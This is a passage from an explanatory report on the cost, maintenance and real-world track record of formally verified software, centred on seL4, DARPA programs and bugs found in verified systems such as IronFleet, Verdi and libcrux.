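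Both forms of containment are attractive for AI because a large model, like the camera software, is too complicated to verify. They would limit the channels through which the model can act, but would not prove whether it does good or harm through the channels it keeps. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House official responsible for policy on formal methods, similarly argues that each component of a verified system may behave exactly as proved while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

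### From HACMS to PROVERS

During the third phase, researchers studied how to use the HACMS tools in small ground robots, military trucks, ship controls, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some included a demonstration on part of the system. Congress later directed the Pentagon to study the program's methods.

DARPA also started new programs to deal with particular obstacles. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), an article in an Army publication, lists several. Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) developed tools for designing attack resistance into a system from the start and checking the design. Other programs deal with old software whose source code no longer exists, or check the data that enters a system. Mills and colleagues report that the Army used formal methods in 2024 to protect an off-road vehicle, so that hackers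 who got in still could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. They are enthusiastic about the technology but call the successes of the past decade "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed" by the armed services.

Verified software has spread slowly partly because specialists are scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. DARPA (2023) announced PROVERS, a program to develop tools for engineers without this expertise and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when software changes. BAE Systems, a defence company, received a $6 million contract under the program, according to Defense and Munitions. Another team, led by Collins Aerospace, is combining seL4 with Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, in tools for ordinary aerospace engineers. Collins Aerospace (2026) also describes using language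 models to write specifications for parsers, the routines that read incoming data, because people can inspect a specification more easily than code.

### Can ordinary engineers use the tools?

The HACMS helicopter work was encouraging because Boeing engineers, including some from the company's defence business, did most of it with some support from the researchers. However, they were applying finished components and tools and did not have to prove anything about seL4.

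*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a BAE project that was closer to everyday practice. The team looked for tools that BAE's software engineers would accept for an existing C++ system. The engineers were proficient developers, but they had no training in formal methods and did not want to learn a new specification language, so the team excluded proof assistants from its survey.

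The researchers also examined tools in which engineers write annotations stating what each function requires and guarantees. In one example, a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9 needed seven lines of annotation, even though the annotated requirement was only that the result be greater than zero. Several of these lines helped the tool prove that the loop ends, which is obvious even to a novice. The engineers found the terms confusing and thought annotating a large codebase would take too long. They also had no written requirements for individual functions to base the annotations on, so someone would have had to work out the specifications first.

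They preferred static analysers, which look for known kinds of error in the code without running it and need no annotations. The analysers had problems too. Together they produced more than 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 of them concerning library code, and some were false alarms. On a small file with several known bugs, two analysers found nothing, and a third gave 17 warnings but missed a memory leak that a fourth caught.

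Li and colleagues worked with a single team and did not run a formal user study, so their results may not apply elsewhere. They also tested existing tools, while PROVERS is supposed to produce better ones. But the engineers in this trial wanted the methods that prove the least, three years after DARPA announced the program.

### The Capstone projects and the missing cost figures

In June 2025 DARPA announced the Resilient Software Systems Capstone, its largest attempt so far to measure costs in practice. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) describes a set of projects of about 24 months each, run jointly with the armed services and NASA. The first uses formal methods on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone made by General Atomics. The projects are meant to measure how much resilience the tools add, what they cost, how long they take to apply and how much expertise they require.

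A large part of the case for formal methods is that they could save time. DARPA hopes to find more errors before testing, which can take 12 to 18 months for a typical software upgrade on an older weapon system. Officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* accept that formal methods cost more at first but expect savings on debugging. Results from the Reaper may overstate the savings for other systems, because the Air Force chose it partly for its low technical and cultural barriers to adoption.

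The cost results were not yet available in May 2026. In the presentation *Provable Security*, Shull (2026), the Pentagon official responsible for advanced computing and software, counts more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's tools to military programs. Shull also reports that a 2025 assessment of one acquisition found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but the slides give no amounts. The Capstone projects are to collect data until 2028. In May 2026, DARPA (2026) asked companies and universities for approaches to software assurance that would fit military limits on cost.

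Shull proposes that military programs adopt formal methods in five levels. At the first level, a contractor supplies an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture. The second level adds descriptions of all valid inputs, the third adds a certificate of memory safety, and the fourth adds proofs of particular properties. Only the fifth level calls for functional correctness, along with proofs of security against defined threats. Shull expects many programs to benefit from the lighter methods. Most of the quadcopter's 80,000 lines of code would probably belong at the third level, and the seL4 kernel at the fifth.

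## How the cost of proof grows with size and change

Much of what is known about how proofs grow still comes from the seL4 kernel, because DARPA's projects will not finish collecting cost data until 2028. seL4's developers kept every version of its specifications, code and proofs. Researchers from the same group have used these records to study whether a team could estimate the cost of a proof before starting it.

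### A quadratic relation

*Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) compared the size of a statement with the size of its proof for 15,018 lemmas, with more than 215,000 lines of proof, all written in Isabelle. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other projects. JinjaThreads is about a language similar to Java, and the other project verifies SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true.

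Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, explains the two measures. The size of a statement is the number of distinct definitions needed to write it, including the definitions those rely on. For example, "deleting a thread leaves every queue correctly linked" needs the definitions of deletion, threads, queues and correct linking, and every definition these rely on. The size of a proof is its length in lines, plus the length of every lemma it depends on in the same project. Without the lemmas, a result proved in one line from a huge theorem would count as easy.

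Many lemmas mention large definitions that their proofs never use. For example, "the kernel is in a valid state or it is not" refers to the whole definition of a valid state, but it is true whatever that definition contains. The researchers therefore also calculated an adjusted size that leaves out unused definitions. The table reports fit as R², which is 1 when a curve matches the data perfectly and 0 when it explains none of the variation.

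| Proof | Lemmas | Definitions behind the main theorem (adjusted) | Lines of proof | Fit, unadjusted | Fit, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 949 | 32,214 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| seL4, executable to abstract specification | 4,143 | 1,746 | 67,856 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| seL4 integrity | 724 | 1,083 | 8,116 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 1,323 | 19,579 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
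| JinjaThreads | 5,215 | 453 | 39,821 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| SAT solvers | 481 | 57 | 21,788 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In all six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of adjusted statement size. On the curve for the seL4 invariants, doubling a statement from 400 to 800 definitions multiplies the length of its proof by 4.6, from about 5,300 lines to about 24,300.

Matichuk's explanation is that a verification has to establish many properties over all of the code. If a kernel has 10 operations and 50 invariants, the proof must show that every operation preserves every invariant, which makes 500 combinations. A kernel twice as large might have 20 operations and 100 invariants, or 2,000 combinations.

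The study measured lines of proof, not working time, but Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) had already found that effort grows in proportion to proof size. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, combine the two results and conclude that effort seems to grow with the square of specification size. They add that this needs more evidence, partly because the studies did not measure exactly the same things.

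### How far the relation can be trusted

A project manager can't calculate the adjusted measure in advance, because only the finished proof shows which definitions it uses. The adjusted measure probably also makes the fit look better than it is, since a longer proof tends to use more definitions. The unadjusted measure is available in advance, but it failed almost completely for confidentiality.

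The four seL4 parts also don't include the proof that connects the C code to the executable specification, so extending the result to lines of code takes a further step.

*Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* (Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues) repeated the analysis on a public library of 215 Isabelle projects. About half had an R² below 0.5 or too little data to fit a curve. Fifty had an R² above 0.7, and the best of these were mainly software verifications, so the relation may hold for proofs about software but not for mathematics in general. Even among the best fits, the coefficient of the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, a factor of about 300. The table shows similar variation. The SAT solver proof has two-thirds as many lines as the proof of the seL4 invariants, although its statement has only 57 definitions, compared with 949. A team could use the relation to guess how much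 proof effort doubling its own system would take, but not to estimate the effort for a new kind of system.

### What modules save

If cost grows with the square of size, several small proofs are cheaper than one large one. Heiser gives the calculation in *seL4*. Verifying a specification of size *n* as a whole costs an amount proportional to *n*². If engineers can divide it into *k* equal modules and verify each separately, the total is

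> *k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*

Splitting a system into ten modules would cut the proof effort to a tenth. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original specification. In the blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), he adds that someone must also prove that the modules together do what the whole system is supposed to do.

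A microkernel gains little from this method. Its designers have already moved out everything that can run as a separate program, which Heiser describes as the easy parts. The functions that remain depend heavily on one another. For instance, the seL4 team's shortcut for reusing memory is safe only because of facts about every object in the kernel, so nobody could verify it as a separate module.

The programs that run on top of seL4 are much easier to separate, because the kernel prevents them from interfering with each other. Most components of LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group built on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines of code. Heiser reports that early trials suggest automatic tools can verify such components one at a time. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) presents a fully automatic proof that the code of a small library used to build such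 systems is functionally correct.

### The price of a million lines

Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years. A million lines is about 115 times as much code, and the effort to verify it would depend heavily on how modular it is.

| Assumption | Calculation | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort is proportional to size | 20 × 115 | about 2,300 |
| Effort grows with the square of size | 20 × 115² | about 264,000 |
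| The code splits into 115 independent modules of seL4's size | 115 × 20 | about 2,300 |
| The code splits into 10 independent programs of 100,000 lines, with quadratic growth inside each | 10 × 20 × 11.5² | about 26,000 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20 person-years include nine for general tools, which would not have to grow with the code. Starting from the other 11 gives about 1,300 person-years for the lowest figure and 145,000 for the highest. The difference between the rows is more informative than any single row, because the same million lines could take a hundred times more work if they can't be split into separate parts.

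In 2005 Hoare and Misra expected that verifying a million lines of code would take over a thousand person-years, including work on the tools and theory. At seL4's rate, it would take a bit more than two thousand if effort is proportional to size. They planned to verify hundreds of separate programs, many of which could have had weaker proofs than seL4's, so their estimate was reasonable for small programs. It would have been far too low for proving functional correctness of the largest ones. If effort grew with the square of size from seL4's starting point, a single program of 100,000 lines would take about 2,600 person-years.

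The calculation uses lines of code, while the study counted definitions in a statement. This substitution matters little within seL4, where Klein and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the length of each kernel call's executable specification and the length of its C code. It can be badly wrong between different systems. For example, a complicated sorting method and a simple one have the same specification but very different amounts of code. In Matichuk's two extreme cases, a 100,000-line program that returns immediately without running the rest would be trivial to verify, while a very short program that checks for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem would be as hard to verify as the theorem.

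Ordinary requirements documents are also a poor basis for estimating how much work a proof will take. Klein and colleagues applied a standard industry method, which measures a program's size from what it does, to the seL4 user manual. The results correlated poorly with the length of both the code and the specifications. A team may therefore have to write a formal specification before it can estimate the proof effort.

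### Comparing verified systems

The next table combines sizes from Heiser's post, in thousands of lines, with Leroy's 2009 figures for the CompCert compiler. Heiser gives effort only for seL4. The last three systems used automatic solvers, and the others used proof assistants. Heiser does not name the peer-reviewed paper he took the comparison from, or two of the systems in it.

| System | What the proof covers | Code | Specification | Proof | Person-years |
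| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 | The kernel's C code meets its specification | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 11 |
| CertiKOS | A kernel for several processor cores meets its specification | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | — |
| SeKVM | A hypervisor protects the data of its virtual machines | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | — |
| CompCert (2009) | Compiled code behaves as the source code does | 5.9 | 4.2 | 32 | 3 |
| Ironclad | Server applications behave as specified | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | — |
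| Anonymous system 1 | Not identified | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | — |
| Anonymous system 2 | Not identified | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | — |

seL4 has 19 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 6 for SeKVM and 5 for Ironclad, which makes it look like the least efficient project in the table. The paper presented similar ratios in a way that suggested large improvements since seL4. Heiser calls this ratio meaningless for two reasons.

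The ratio of proof lines to code lines doesn't measure how much the proof establishes. Proving only half of a sorting routine's specification takes fewer lines of proof than proving all of it, but the code is the same, so the project that proves less has the better ratio.

The other reason is the quadratic relation. If proof length grows with the square of the specification's length, a larger system will have a worse ratio even when its engineers work just as efficiently. Dividing the proof by the square of the specification (both in thousands of lines) gives 6.9 for seL4 and 8.3 for SeKVM, so seL4 no longer looks worse.

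Heiser leads the seL4 work and has an interest in this conclusion, but his objection to the ratio is sound. His alternative has weaknesses too. The same division gives 48 for CertiKOS, seven times seL4's figure. A line of specification in one language may express more than a line in another, and Matichuk's study counted definitions instead of lines. There are too few systems to tell whether the quadratic relation holds between projects as well as within them.

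Even the raw figures are uncertain. The paper gave a proof-to-code ratio of 7.5 for the second anonymous system, but the sizes in Heiser's post, some of which update the paper's, give a ratio of about 2.4.

seL4 took 11 person-years for 165,000 lines of proof, or 15,000 lines per person-year. CompCert's rate was about 11,000. The rates for code differ more, at about 770 lines per person-year for seL4 and 2,000 for CompCert. This is consistent with effort depending on the length of the proof, but effort is known for only these two projects, which is too few to establish this.

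Systems verified with automatic solvers seem to need shorter proofs. Heiser roughly estimates a fivefold improvement for specifications of the same size, but he thought in 2025 that solvers had no chance of handling a system as complex as seL4 soon. Shorter proofs don't guarantee easy work either. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, which relies on a solver, and write that industry still makes little use of such tools because applying them takes significant effort.

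### What happens when the code changes

Programmers keep changing software after they finish it, and a proof about the old version doesn't automatically cover the new one. Sometimes the checker accepts the old proof for the new code. Often the proof fails at some step, and someone has to find out whether the code is wrong or the proof just needs repair.

seL4's original design left waiting threads in their queues until the scheduler came across them. Suppose the programmers decide to remove such threads immediately, so that the scheduler can run the first thread it finds. They may need to edit only a few lines. But the new scheduler is correct only if every thread in a queue is able to run, which was not true before. The team must now prove that every kernel operation preserves this new invariant, including operations that nobody edited. Lemmas about the old search will fail, and so may other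 lemmas that depend on them.

Proofs can also break even if the code hasn't changed. Matichuk points out that a proof depends on the proof assistant, shared libraries and tools that generate parts of the specification, and a new version of any of these may require repairs to the proof. Better automation can reduce the work. Matichuk developed a language in which engineers can write their own automatic proof procedures, and used it to shorten several existing seL4 proofs considerably.

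The studies of seL4's effort described above cover only the first version of each proof. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* lists as an open question how much rework is needed after fixing code errors found by verification. Aspinall and Kaliszyk (2016), in *Towards Formal Proof Metrics*, call maintaining and extending large proofs "a considerable challenge" but don't estimate the typical effort. seL4's proofs grew from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to over 600,000 in 2017 and well over a million by March 2026, while the kernel grew only to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines. This growth is only indirect evidence of the effort needed to maintain proofs, because much of it comes from new theorems and new processors, and it doesn't show how much work repairs alone took.

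Proofs are far easier to maintain when a tool can redo nearly all of the work automatically. A message in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5* describes a system with 250,000 lines of SPARK, a language designed for automatic verification. The proof has 152,927 verification conditions. Tools prove 98.76% of them without help, and the other 1,900 or so need extra lemmas or manual review. A full check takes three hours, but a recheck after a small change takes about 15 minutes, so the developers always rerun the proof before committing. SPARK projects often prove only that a program is free of run-time errors, a much weaker property than the functional correctness proved for seL4, so stronger theorems may not be as quick to check.

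### Moving seL4's proofs to new processors

The original seL4 proof applied to 32-bit Arm processors. Other processors have different registers and organise memory differently, so some of the kernel's code has to change for each one. The team then has to redo the parts of the proof that depend on that code.

The functional-correctness proof of seL4 for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design, was complete in June 2020, according to *RISC-V (RV64) is the third ISA with verified seL4* (2020). The German company HENSOLDT Cyber made the work possible. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) announced the machine-code proof in May 2021. The integrity proof followed that summer, and *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* later reported the last of the main security theorems.

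The 64-bit Arm version took longer, although these processors are more common. In a comment under the May 2021 post, Heiser wrote that one unfinished proof, probably this one, still needed "a few person-years" of specialist work and was not fully funded. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, had funding in 2022 for the invariants but not for either of the two refinement proofs or the theorems that build on them, according to its *seL4 verification roadmap*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later funded the functional-correctness proof.

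*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced the proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm in 2026. The team had described the same result for 32-bit Arm by 2014. Part of the delay was technical. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, explains that the 64-bit version supports virtual processors and floating-point calculations. The kernel loads the data for both into physical registers, where it may remain when another program starts to run. The earlier security proofs did not have to deal with this possible leak, so the team had to develop new techniques. The project also had to wait for funding, so the number of years overstates the amount of work.

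Proofcraft is trying to reduce the work that later ports require. Its *seL4 verification* lists plans to separate the processor-dependent parts of the proof from the rest, and to automate verification for new hardware boards.

### The real-time variant

Adding a feature can affect more of a proof than supporting a new processor does. seL4's mixed-criticality version (MCS) lets urgent tasks share a processor safely with less important ones by limiting how much time each may use. In Heiser's example, a network driver may run for at most 2 microseconds out of every 10, so even a faulty driver leaves 80% of the time for other tasks. These limits required changes in many places, to both the kernel's code and the calls that programs make to it.

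Slides for an August 2020 keynote, *The Formally Verified seL4 Microkernel High-Assurance Foundation* (2020), gave that year as the expected completion date for the MCS verification. In 2026, nearly six years after the keynote, seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced that Proofcraft had proved functional correctness for MCS on RISC-V. This was still about a year earlier than planned in seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap*, which had scheduled the C verification for completion in the third quarter of 2027.

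Users could run MCS before then, but without a proof. Under the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap*, developers may add a feature to the main version of the kernel only if they have verified it or if it leaves the verified configurations unchanged. Other features stay in separate branches, sometimes for years, and their design may still change if the proof uncovers a flaw. This rule protects the existing theorems, but users who want a new feature must often either wait or give up the proof.

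The 2026 result covers functional correctness on one type of processor. Proofcraft will port the proof to 64-bit Arm under DARPA's PROVERS program. According to its roadmap, MCS can become seL4's default version only when all the existing proofs, including the security proofs, also apply to it.

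## Where verified systems failed, and how widely they are used

Keeping a proof up to date is worth the expense only if verified systems fail less often, or less badly, than unverified ones. seL4's record is good, but the kernel's developers, who are not neutral, reported it. Outsiders have searched thoroughly for bugs in only a few verified systems. Apart from the Csmith tests of CompCert, the best such search covers distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even if one crashes or the network loses a message.

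### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months examining three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and simulates other operating system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

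| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports that every program has passed |
| Boundary with unverified code | 11 | Verdi erases its old saved data before writing the new copy, so a crash in between loses data |

The boundary code connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Of its eleven bugs, five involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on memory or message size. For example, Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its boundary code sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Nine of the eleven bugs could make a server crash or hang. None were in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

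One crash in code generated from verified source was caused by memory use, which the proof did not cover. A function in Verdi calls itself once for every entry that another server has missed. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, these nested calls used up the memory reserved for them.

To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of code so that the server no longer filtered out duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee. The original server did filter duplicates, so the gap caused no wrong results, but a programmer could later have broken the filter without the proof failing.

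IronFleet mistakenly shipped with a 64-bit solver and 32-bit libraries, so the solver crashed. The verifier then printed one message saying there were no errors and another saying the solver had died. The build tool read only the first message, so it accepted every program, including one that asserted a falsehood. A separate bug made the verifier report success if the user interrupted it.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, although Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for such bugs. They also sampled 555 bug reports from one year of four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked. However, those 12 bugs made up about 2% of the reports, so a proof of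 the protocol alone would have prevented few of the bugs that users reported. Another 390 reports concerned management tools and data storage on single machines. The researchers warn against comparing the total bug counts of the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones have far more features and users.

They then built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One test disables pieces of the program and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be missing a requirement.

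### What the Wi-Fi and isolation proofs left out

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the two sides exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. In the mid-2000s researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on it called KRACK. An attacker blocks the device's reply to the third message, so the network sends that message again. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets a counter. The encryption is secure only if the device never uses the same counter value twice with one key. After the reset, the device reuses earlier values, which lets the attacker decrypt some of the traffic.

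KRACK doesn't reveal the key, so the theorem remained true. The proof didn't cover when a device installs the key or what then happens to the counter. Manufacturers changed their software so that a device doesn't reinstall a key it is already using. Researchers later analysed the repaired protocol with models that include key installation and counters.

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts running them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in its cache, where later access is faster. An attacker can cause a wrong guess that fetches data from a location determined by a secret, then work out the secret by timing access to several locations to see which is fastest.

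Proofs of isolation, including seL4's, assumed a processor in which discarded instructions leave no trace and programs can't learn anything from timing. Spectre showed that real processors violate this assumption. Manufacturers and programmers have since blocked many known variants of the attack by changing processors, compilers and operating systems. Researchers have added speculative execution to some formal models, mostly to check small pieces of code. A general guarantee is harder because manufacturers do not publish everything that affects a processor's timing.

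Simpler timing leaks are easier to prevent. *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, a set of slides by Bhargavan, describes a check that rejects source code if it divides secret numbers, compares them, or uses them to choose a branch or a position in an array. While verifying their Rust code, the researchers found KyberSlash, a timing leak caused by division that was also present in other implementations of the same encryption method. The check covers only source code, so the compiler or processor may still introduce a leak.

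### Bugs reported in 2025 and 2026

The most disputed recent case is libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, also called CE Labs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and the other four were in specifications or proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

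Three of those four concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM works with numbers from 0 to 3328 and compresses some of them to *d* bits. To decompress a number *y*, a program multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. Rounding in this way means adding half the divisor before dividing and discarding the remainder:

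> decompress(*y*) = ⌊(3329 × *y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋

The libcrux specification added 1664 (half of 3329, rounded down) both when compressing, where that is correct, and when decompressing, where it should have added 2^(*d*−1). With *d* = 1, it therefore decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), a post by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, claims that the wrong formula disagrees with the standard on every input. This claim is slightly too strong, since both formulas turn 0 into 0 when *d* = 11.

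A second specification left out a conversion step during encryption. In both cases the program was correct, so checking the proof that connected it to the specifications should have exposed the mistakes. But the build system was set to accept that proof without checking it.

The third error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, always fit in a single bit. Someone had apparently copied the bound from a similar lemma. The build system skipped slow proofs by default, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automatic process that turned this check on. The project's documentation still listed the file as fully verified.

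*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives the developers' side. The post appeared before Symbolic Software published these three errors, and it states that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. It describes the library as a pre-release. It also says that every change must pass a check of all the code, which is hard to reconcile with build settings that skip proofs by default. Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits and is a party to the dispute, but a reader can confirm the wrong constant and the false bound with simple arithmetic.

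Some of the errors outside the proofs have official fixes. Lutra Security's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) reproduces an August 2026 vulnerability record that lists corrected versions for faults such as inadequate secret-key checks. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) also argues that the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for the prover doesn't always preserve the program's meaning, which would weaken even a completed proof.

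*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a similar specification error in security software that AI coding agents wrote and verified in SPARK. In FrodoKEM, another encryption method, one routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. Every proof succeeded, and so did the tests for the smallest version. Tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

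### The causes compared

| Cause | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Faulty code outside the proof | Ten of the boundary bugs in Verdi and Chapar; nine vulnerabilities in libcrux and the related library; lean-zip's archive reader |
| Wrong or incomplete specification | Duplicate requests in IronFleet; two ML-KEM specifications; FrodoKEM |
| Something missing from the model | Key installation in Wi-Fi; processor timing; memory for nested calls in Verdi |
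| Tools that reported success without a completed check | IronFleet's build tool; the interrupted verifier; the false libcrux lemma |
| A checker that accepted an invalid proof | None |

None of these failures involved a proof checker's kernel examining an invalid proof and accepting it. The closest case is the false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean accepted because the user had told it to trust compiled code. Trail of Bits reports that the bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and that volunteers and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. Nobody had discovered the bug through a failure in a real system.

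This is weaker evidence about checkers than it looks, because few people have searched checkers for bugs as hard as they have searched the code around them. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the core of each verifier from their study. Still, a user who wants to reduce risk should first test specifications and boundary code, and confirm that the build system runs the proofs.

### Thirty-two deployed systems

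Huang and colleagues tried to find out how widely verified software was used. Many industrial projects never appear in journals, so the team began circulating a questionnaire in December 2020. The responses covered 20 systems, 10 of them relevant. Together, the questionnaire and a literature search had produced 65 candidates by October 2021. The team kept 32 that had both a proof and some form of deployment, and confirmed that 21 of these were still in use or under development.

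Their definition of deployment is generous. A system qualifies if several users rely on it in production or if anyone can download it. The list therefore ranges from nuclear protection software to CoCon, a website for managing conference submissions that two academic conferences had used, with about 70 and 110 users.

Nineteen of the survey's 32 entries are listed under functional correctness. Four more are compilers with proofs that they preserve a program's behaviour, and most of the rest have narrower safety or security properties. The 28 systems with listed sizes range from 700 to 976,000 lines, with a median of about 28,000. The largest is Quark, a web browser, but only its kernel is verified. The Hyper-V hypervisor is listed under functional correctness, although its team never finished the proof. The table is therefore a poor guide to how much code has a completed proof.

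The developers reported both savings and costs:

- Four teams measured lower costs after they introduced formal verification. Their systems were the software of the C-130J transport plane, the Eurofighter's flight controls, a Dutch road tunnel's control system and iFACTS, which helps British air-traffic controllers.
- Fourteen reported performance problems, either in the finished software or in tools that took too long to run.
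- Seven thought an average developer would find their methods difficult.
- Twenty-two relied on parts that they had not verified. In CoCon, a bug in the unverified web interface allowed the kind of privacy violation that the proof ruled out for the core.

iFACTS, the SPARK system whose developers rerun the proof before every commit, has been in full operation since November 2011. It took more than 50 person-years, and engineers from varied backgrounds learned the methods in a week of formal training. UK airspace capacity reportedly rose by an average of 15% in 2012, but that reflects what the software does for controllers and not what its proof added.

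Several teams found that verifying a new version took far less work than the original proof. seL4's developers put the work for one large new feature at under 10% of the initial effort. The years of work on seL4's real-time version suggest that this isn't always true. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their sources describe successes, often in the developers' own words, and that they found little information about maintenance. Their list therefore shows that verified software can be used in many industries, but not how often attempts at verification succeed.

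### Verified cryptography in browsers and cloud services

Cryptographic code is probably the most widely used kind of verified software. Firefox and Linux use code from HACL*, a library that researchers at Inria, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University developed in the F* language. According to Bhargavan, who helped develop HACL*, 245,000 lines of verified F* now produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The survey lists an earlier total of 31,000 lines. The F* proofs cover memory safety and functional correctness, but users must still trust F* and the compilers.

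HACL*'s developers found mistakes in its specifications twice in nine years of use. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code and make up little more than 1% of the total. Verification also let the developers prove that an aggressive optimisation was correct, which helped them make one widely used algorithm about 2% faster than the previous fastest version.

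Amazon's s2n, which encrypts network connections, has a much smaller verified part. The survey lists 700 lines of code and more than three person-years of work. Amazon also uses verified code in its general cryptographic library. Kobeissi compared this library with libcrux and found the same types of failure in both, but found that the projects differ greatly in how they document the limits of their proofs and how regularly they run those proofs.

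Apple has verified its own code for the new quantum-resistant standards. According to hasheddan's short summary, *Apple publishes corecrypto with formal verification proofs for quantum-secure ML-KEM and ML-DSA*, the proofs establish that the code follows the published standards, and the work began with iMessage. Apple calls these the strongest known results for any widely deployed implementation.

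These companies and researchers name the products that contain verified code, but not how many connections or devices use it. The code has a very large number of users because it is in Firefox, Linux and iMessage. But the amount of verified code is small, and most of the software even in these products is unverified.

Microsoft is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, in Rust and verifying them with Lean. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a bug this work uncovered in a function that produces a long stream of bytes. A program can request the stream in pieces. If a piece began partway through an eight-byte block, the function wrote later blocks over bytes it had just produced, so the output was wrong. ML-KEM requests the stream in pieces, so the bug could have affected it. SymCrypt's team found the same bug independently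 by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

Verification may find fewer errors in software that is already well tested. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities and attributes this to Rust's existing tests. The work did find some incorrect results from special processor instructions and some faulty documentation.

### Why adoption concentrated in small, stable components

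Cryptographic routines take unusually little effort to verify for the protection they give. They are small, which matters if the effort of proof grows faster than code size. Published standards define the correct output exactly, so engineers don't have to work out the requirements, although they can still copy a formula wrongly, as in libcrux. The algorithms change rarely, so a proof remains useful for years. One library can serve many products, which spreads the effort of verifying it but also means that a single mistake could expose them all.

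Developers can also easily replace an old routine with a verified one that has the same inputs and outputs, but larger systems are harder to replace. ExpressOS, a verified kernel for mobile phones, imitated Android's interface and added about 16% to the time needed to load web pages. Its developers examined 383 known vulnerabilities and concluded that its design would have prevented 364 of them. Users still did not adopt it, and Huang and colleagues blame incompatibility with existing software.

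Frequent change is another obstacle, because many companies release new versions every day. Companies also find it easier to hire testers than verification specialists. Many of the research projects the survey first considered ended soon after their developers finished the proof, and Microsoft retired the tool it had used on Hyper-V.

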